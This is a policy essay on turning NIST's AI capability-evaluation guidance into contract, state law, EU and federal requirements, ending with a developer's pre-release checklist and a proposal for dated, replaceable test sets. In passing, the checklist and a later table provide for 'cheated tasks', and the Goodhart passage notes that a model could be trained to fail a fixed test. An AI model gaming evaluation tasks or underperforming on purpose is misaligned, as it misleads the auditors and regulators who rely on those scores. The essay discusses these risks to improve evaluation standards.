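**Purchasing.** The electricity company that tried the model on a copy of its network could put this in its contract:

> The seller shall test the delivered version of the model according to the January 2026 draft of AI 800-2. The seller shall run each task at least five times, give the buyer the result of every run, and keep all transcripts for three years.

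The company could easily check compliance with the second sentence. The first is weaker, because AI 800-2 leaves the choice of tasks and harness to the evaluator. Two sellers could comply with it and still deliver scores that aren't comparable, so the company would also have to specify the tasks.

A legislature can write NIST guidance into law by copying the text or by referring to it. If the reference includes future editions, NIST's staff can change legal duties by revising the document. But a federal agency that incorporates an outside document into a regulation may refer only to a fixed edition, so a later revision has no legal effect until the agency amends the regulation.

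Some state laws protect companies that follow federal guidance. A 2018 Ohio law gives a company that suffers a data breach a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Texas has a similar provision for AI, which protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Under laws like these, "shall" in a standard only marks what a company must do to keep the protection. A company without the protection can still defend its precautions in other ways.

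Federal guidance could be used in court to argue that a developer failed to take reasonable care. Suppose criminals use the developer's model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues for negligence. The hospital's lawyers could argue that AI 800-2 warned evaluators about weak elicitation and that the developer had tested with only one harness. The developer could reply that the document was a draft and that its competitors also used only one harness. That defense might fail. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios that could have picked up storm warnings, although most of the industry did not supply them. The hospital would still have to prove that the model, rather than another tool, made the attack possible.

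### The cybersecurity precedent

NIST's cybersecurity documents have already taken most of these routes. In February 2013, President Barack Obama told NIST to develop a voluntary framework for companies that run critical infrastructure, and NIST published it a year later. In May 2017, President Donald Trump ordered the heads of federal agencies to use it, though it remained voluntary for private companies. The framework lists outcomes, such as controlling who can log in to a system, but lets each organisation decide how far to go, so an assessor can't use it to pass or fail anyone, even an agency that has been ordered to use it.

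The Defense Department needed something stricter for its suppliers. NIST's SP 800-171, published in 2015, lists requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. The second revision has 110 requirements, including multifactor authentication, which means users must prove their identity in a second way besides entering a password. The department's contracts required suppliers to implement the document by the end of 2017.

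For years, most suppliers assessed themselves. Under the department's scoring method, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, so the lowest possible score is −203. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its actual score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

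The department has since introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which outside assessors check many of the suppliers that handle sensitive information. Its contract rule took effect in November 2025 and phases in the outside assessments from November 2026, so routine independent checks are due to start more than ten years after NIST issued its guidance. A supplier can pass conditionally with 88 of the 110 points, but only certain gaps are permitted, and it must close them within 180 days.

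The comparison with AI has limits. An assessor can check whether a system requires a second proof of identity by trying to log in without one, and another assessor will usually get the same answer. But two auditors of the intrusion tasks could honestly report 17 and 22 per cent because they used different harnesses. The practices in AI 800-2 that most resemble the 110 requirements are clerical, such as recording the model version and keeping complete logs, and buyers could put those into contracts now.

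### The instruments now in force or on their way

None of the current instruments contains a public, ready-made method for measuring a dangerous capability:

| Instrument | Status in late November 2026 | Measurement method |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; annual audits from 2028 | None; the developer describes its own |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; state procedures due by January 2028 | None; would-be assessors propose their own |
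| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; auditors must register from 2029 | None; it governs who may audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Final text signed in March 2026; in force from January 2027 | None; the developer describes its own |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | "Standardised protocols", which others have to supply |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | None |
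| Agreement between the NIST centre and the General Services Administration | Announced by NIST | None in the public notice |

Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, they must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess capability thresholds. Each year, an auditor must check whether they complied and assess their internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

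The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In accounting, these are rules on planning, evidence and reporting. They do not cover breaking into networks, so the auditor would start from the developer's own framework. If it contained the 20 per cent threshold, the auditor would check whether the developer had tested the model as promised and acted on the result.

A developer that doesn't comply with its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so the wording of a threshold has legal consequences. With 43 successes on the 200 tasks, or 21.5 per cent, the developer would have crossed a threshold defined as a score on those tasks. If the framework instead referred to intrusion tasks in general, lawyers could argue about the confidence interval. A cautious lawyer might advise a vaguer threshold,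 which would be harder to breach and to audit. The legislature could counter this by requiring developers to specify the tasks, settings and rule for uncertainty for every threshold.

The Act also covers larger disasters than the developer had in mind. It applies to risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A threshold that the developer derived from average losses of $100,000 per break-in would be a poor measure of those risks. Under one heading, cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The Act also excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form, which is a legal version of the comparison group in an uplift study.

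Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets federal guidance become binding. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency must designate qualifying federal laws, regulations or guidance documents, and a developer can declare that it will comply with the Act by following one of them. The state then treats the developer as compliant as long as it follows the document, and any failure to do so violates the Act. To qualify, a document must contain incident-reporting standards at least roughly as strict as those of Illinois, be intended to reduce catastrophic risk, and require independent audits. None of the six NIST documents seems to qualify, because none requires an audit. If NIST wanted a later document to qualify, it would have to mark clearly which sentences are requirements, since a developer could otherwise be fined for ignoring a suggestion.

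Under SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider existing standards and guidance when it writes its criteria, so it could draw on AI 800-2. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version in which a state commission would have written the standards. The enacted version leaves more room for new methods, but two designated organisations may measure the same ability differently.

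Nobody has to hire such an organisation, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This puts the reasonable-care route into statute. A good audit can help the developer, but a court may still ask whether the tasks or the harness were adequate.

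AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors by January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), unregistered people may not offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit after that date, and auditors must give clients a signed statement that they followed the law's procedures. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so a test of a model's capabilities might not qualify.

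New York's RAISE Act does not require audits. Advocates pushed for an audit requirement there and in California without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53 of 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules. It may also approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for reporting incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York Join​s California*. Illinois allows broader use of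 federal texts, since New York's provision covers only incident reporting.

State laws could still change or be struck down. In a December 2025 order on national AI policy, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. The Act doesn't specify the protocols. For now, developers can rely on a 2025 code of practice, whose signatories promise rigorous tests and serious elicitation but have no common set of tasks. Once a harmonised European standard exists, the authorities will presume that developers who follow it comply with the duties it covers. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts,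 and demand access to it through an API or to its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. NIST's guidance has no formal status in this system, though European standards writers can borrow from it.

The White House accord commits its signatories to independent assessments but does not specify what they should measure. NIST's agreement with the General Services Administration may matter more in practice. NIST announced that it will support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform through which federal agencies can use AI models. The platform's purchasing terms could require every seller to provide logs and uncertainty estimates, and Congress would not have to vote on the requirement.

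### The classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is the only federal instrument under which the government itself measures a dangerous capability. It gives three departments, acting partly through the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The departments must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director determines which models qualify after consulting other officials. NIST has only a consultative role, through the Commerce Department.

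A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early to use in strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out reading the section as a licensing requirement.

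Lawyers nevertheless advise companies to take the order seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points to what the order creates, including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that developers decide whether to allow for the 30 days in their release plans, and says the order could lay the groundwork for stronger federal oversight. The cybersecurity framework of 2014 also began as a voluntary arrangement between government and industry.

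In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch an error. If the classified benchmark had grading faults like those in τ-bench, a developer could learn that its model was covered and have no way to show that the result was wrong. An agency with both roles could also change the threshold after seeing a score.

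Liu proposes keeping the benchmark classified to protect it from attackers and contamination. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors between developers and the agencies responsible for decisions. The government would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which are missing from the order.

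These centres take no money from the developers they would assess, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff, so they would be well placed to find a technical fault in the benchmark. But they depend on the government and, Liu notes, have working relationships with the agencies in question. That would make them less free to embarrass the agency that set the threshold. An inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearance could also review a sample of the decisions.

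The benchmark is also of little use in an ordinary audit, because an auditor without clearance can't use a secret threshold as a criterion. The hypothetical developer's model could score below 20 per cent on its own tasks and still be a covered frontier model, or score above 20 per cent and not be one, and the public could not tell why.

### What a developer would do before a release

Suppose the developer plans to release its next model on 1 June 2028, with early access for trusted partners from 4 May. It could use the federal documents in this order:

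1. **List the duties.** The legal staff write down which laws, contracts and public promises apply, and which edition of which document each one refers to. They mark every "shall" and keep the recommendations on a separate list.
2. **Describe the attacker.** With AI 800-1, the developer decides whose misuse it is worried about and how much money and skill those people have. This sets the elicitation budget.
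3. **Write the claim and the threshold.** Staff complete the first stage of AI 800-2 and publish the threshold in the safety framework before anyone has seen a score.
4. **Fix the protocol.** They set the number of tasks and attempts, the range of token budgets, the rule for cheated tasks and the date after which nobody may change these.
5. **Secure the test.** They apply the October 2026 practices on control incidents before the first run.
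6. **Run and analyse.** They test a version without safeguards and use AI 800-3 to choose the right confidence interval. If the result turns on what novices can do with the model's help, they plan an uplift study with SP 2400-801, which takes months and has to start much earlier.
7. **Offer the government access.** Thirty days before 4 May is 4 April, so the developer should ask well before then whether the model is covered.
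8. **Let an outsider check.** The auditor receives the logs, the protocol and the list of recommendations the developer didn't follow, with a reason for each.
9. **Decide and publish.** The developer chooses its safeguards and writes the transparency report. In Illinois, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part, no later than the day of release.
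10. **Set the next test.** The developer names the changes that would make the result obsolete, such as a better harness or a new tool.

A list of rejected recommendations, with reasons, takes little effort to write and is useful in later disputes. An auditor, buyer or judge can examine a specific reason, such as "We made one attempt per task because 600 tasks gave a narrower interval than five attempts at 120," but can't check a general statement that the company "aligns with NIST guidance."

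The process would also cost a small developer more, relative to its size, than a large one. The state laws limit this problem by applying most duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A purchasing condition applies to developers of any size unless the buyer adds a similar threshold.

### For and against standardising now

The best argument for acting soon is that Illinois will require audits from 2028, whether or not anyone has written a method for them. By MultiState's count, that leaves about a year and a half from the law's passage to build the necessary expertise. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If no common standard exists by then, the first large auditing firms will set one through their own practices, while developers pay them as clients. A public draft would at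 least let outsiders object to what the standard contains.

A common method would also let buyers compare scores, which is difficult now because of gaps in published results. It would make developers more accountable too, because they would have to explain any departure from a written procedure.

Critics reply that the methods aren't ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A standard could lock in today's mistakes. NIST published its first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and had not finalized it 28 months later. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate held, the length would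 grow by a factor of 2^(28/4.7), or about 60, over 28 months of drafting, and tasks that were hard when drafting began would be useless for testing models by the end.

Goodhart's law also applies to a fixed test. Once penalties depend on results on the 200 tasks, a developer could even train its model to fail them.

A government standard could give false reassurance if buyers treat a pass as a reason to stop running their own checks. Suppose 20 of 100 models are more dangerous than a policy allows. Without a standard, careful buyers run their own checks and catch 12, so they miss eight. A standard test catches ten. If buyers rely on it alone, they miss the other ten, two more than before. If they keep checking and catch the same proportion of the remaining ten, they miss only four.

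In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) finds no shared method for measuring whether standards achieve their goals of innovation and trust. Standards often trail the technology, particularly in generative AI, and governments can misuse them to keep foreign competitors out. Lane proposes evaluating a standard like any other intervention, by measuring outcomes before and after it is introduced and using a comparison group. To test a draft audit standard, NIST could give ten firms the same model and logs, have five use the draft, and check whether those five agree with each other more closely than the other five do. Ten firms are too few for a precise answer, but the trial could reveal clauses that competent people interpret differently.

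The objections apply mostly to fixed tasks, harnesses and pass marks. They apply much less to rules on keeping logs, stating the number of attempts and setting the scoring rule in advance. A developer that optimised for those rules would keep better records. NIST and the standards bodies could make these rules requirements first and leave the rest as advice marked with its date of issue.

### Dated editions and replaceable tests

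Cybersecurity also shows the risk of tying a requirement to the latest edition of a document. The Defense Department's contract clause called for the edition of SP 800-171 in force when the government invited bids. NIST's third revision, due in May 2024, would therefore have applied to new contracts at once, although suppliers and assessors had prepared for the second. Just before it was published, the department froze the requirement at the second revision. Ohio's law instead gives companies one year to conform after a framework changes. For AI, a year may be too long for a set of test tasks, though it is reasonable for documentation rules.

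A standard could therefore keep parts that age at different speeds in separate documents:

| Part | Example | Who changes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | State the claim and the uncertainty | Standards body | Every five years or so |
| Procedure | Number of attempts, token budgets, treatment of cheating | Standards body, with NIST's advice | Every year |
| Test set | 200 intrusion tasks, partly hidden | A testing body | When tasks leak or models solve most of them |
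| Threshold | 20 per cent | Legislature, regulator or published company policy | When the estimate of harm changes |

A law could refer to the principles directly and to the current procedure by its date. Each test set would have an expiry date, after which auditors could no longer cite its scores as evidence about new models. If a testing body lost its funding, its old tasks would then drop out of use instead of being used to certify ever stronger models.

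When the testing body replaces the tasks, it may also need to change the threshold, because 20 per cent on the old set may not mean the same as 20 per cent on the new one. It can estimate the equivalent score by running both sets on the same models for a while. If three models score 12, 20 and 30 per cent on the old tasks and 9, 15 and 24 per cent on the new ones, the old threshold of 20 per cent corresponds to about 15 per cent on the new set. With 200 new tasks, that figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the body would need more models or more tasks before anyone's legal duties depended on the conversion.
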